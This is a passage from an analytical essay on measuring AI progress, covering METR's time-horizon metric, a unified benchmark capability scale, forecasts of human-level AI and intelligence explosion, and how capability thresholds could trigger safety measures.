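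The inspection paradox may matter less than Gans suggests. An ordinary benchmark averages over questions rather than gaps, so it understates users' risk only if its questions are easier than users' tasks. They often are, because test designers prefer tidy questions.

Gans also argues that bigger models reduce errors without making reliability more even. With twice as many pylons, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and walkers still spend 80% of the distance on the longer planks. This assumes that the builder adds a pylon to every gap. If the builder instead adds one only in the middle of each 8-metre gap, the average experienced gap falls to 3.6 metres, almost as low as the 3.4 metres from doubling the number of pylons. AI companies can likewise train their models on the weaknesses they are able to find.

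### METR's time horizon

Forecasting the whole field is in one respect easier than forecasting particular tasks, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out. The best evidence for the linear model is that a single overall score has followed a steady trend for years and helps predict results on other tests, which wouldn't happen if AI abilities had nothing in common.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where "length" means how long a skilled person takes. METR measures it as follows:

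1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

If a model completes 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. The model may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures how difficult the task is, not how long the AI works.

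Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, lists several results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last row comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
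| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every five months. The 2025 paper put the doubling time at seven months since 2019 but noted a possible speed-up from 2024. It gave OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. Extrapolating from that to February 2026 gives about five hours with a seven-month doubling time and about ten with a four-month one. The ten-hour forecast was close to the measured 12 hours.

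Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

METR's measurements of AI time horizons are now very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and METR had few harder ones. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its 2026 task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to METR (2026), only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had human completion times.

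### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one long record. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.
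- σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It gives 50% when C equals D.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, and gave that test an α of 1. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83% for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65.

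The best models' capability scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. These scores accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. This is good evidence that the scores measure something more general than skill at one test. The same progress looks linear on the capability scale but exponential in time horizons, so neither curve shows how fast "intelligence" itself is growing.

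Ho and colleagues also checked how well a forecast made in September 2024 would have predicted the next year's progress. It would have been slightly too low, probably because companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The researchers had deliberately chosen a hard moment to forecast from. When they used a computer to search the whole record for a change of pace, they found that progress had sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024.

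One number doesn't describe every model equally well. Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse at identifying places in pictures, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted at identifying places. The ranking of newer models also depends on the subject. Epoch AI uses Ho and colleagues' method for its capabilities index, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software. The method also has the weighting problem, since splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence.

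### From benchmarks to real work

The tasks behind these trends are tidier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that a computer can score all of METR's original tasks automatically and that none involves working with anyone else. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges many of these differences, and says its human times are probably too long because the people it hired didn't know the projects.

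A model's results vary a lot even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of two to three hours, depending on the version of the test. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose two-hour task fails therefore can't assume that trying again will eventually work.

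In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other kinds of tasks, including driving and using a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model might manage days of one kind of work and only minutes of another.

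METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

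OpenAI's published success rates on its own research tasks provide a check on the trend. In October 2026, its agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably around two hours. That is far below the 16 hours or more that leading models reach on METR's tasks. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, since OpenAI's researchers know their projects and would finish the same task sooner than METR's contractors.

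Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that popular forecasts are badly misleading. He finds that the horizons expected from the trend at 80% success are 33 to 41 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the observed horizons are far shorter than the trend implies, but OpenAI's agents have still improved fast. By October they succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Unless researchers had begun to give them easier work, the length of task they could do at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

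A one-number forecast is good enough for estimating how fast models will improve over the next year or two at tasks like those in the benchmarks. A company deciding how much computing power to buy could reasonably use one. But such a forecast is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

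### When will AI reach human level?

Forecasts of "human-level" AI can differ by decades because people have different milestones in mind. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Here are its medians, which assume that the milestone arrives this century, beside two forecasts from November 2026:

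| Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts: 2050; superforecasters: 2047 |
| Superintelligence that can fully automate AI research | Zvi Mowshowitz: somewhat under 50% likely in 2027 |
| An intelligence explosion | Daniel Kokotajlo: 2027 |

The second forecast comes from Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* and the third from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the well-known scenario *AI 2027*.

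The definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress. Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo are two individuals who worry a great deal about AI, and both wrote after METR had published evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones notes that most people who fear such outcomes still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

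But the forecast date depends heavily on the word "every" in the panel's question. Suppose AI reaches the human level at five abilities, the first in 2026 and the others in 2028, 2030, 2036 and 2048. It then matches people at most of the five by 2030, but not at every one until 2048. If the first ability is breaking into computer networks, AI poses a serious danger from 2026, and someone who had heard only the 2048 date would be badly unprepared for it.

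If AI abilities developed as a child's do, the forecast dates for different abilities would be closer together, and a single date would be enough for most purposes. The more uneven the abilities are, the less useful a single date is. AI could also automate AI research before it automates many ordinary kinds of work, and that could make the rest happen sooner. The later dates would then depend on the earlier ones.

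### What should trigger safety measures?

A government could require strict safety measures once AI matches people at most cognitive tasks. This rule is easy to explain and might cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. But companies could argue for years about which tasks count, and Schneider's warning about missed signs also applies.

The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress by AI itself, which the company can meet through either observed or expected acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future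 models. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, a rule tied to its much broader milestone wouldn't take effect for another two decades.

Separate thresholds work only if someone can measure each ability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the figures from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

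METR also states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much faster research is going.

This threshold concerns the pace of progress across many tasks, so a single index is a reasonable way to track it. People need direct tests for hacking and weapons design, because a model can be far better or worse at these than they would expect from its overall score. The overall score can still help them decide when to test. A regulator could require a company to repeat all its tests for dangerous abilities whenever a model's score rose by a fixed amount, even if nobody expected a problem. Testers would also need time to look for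 dangerous abilities that nobody has listed.
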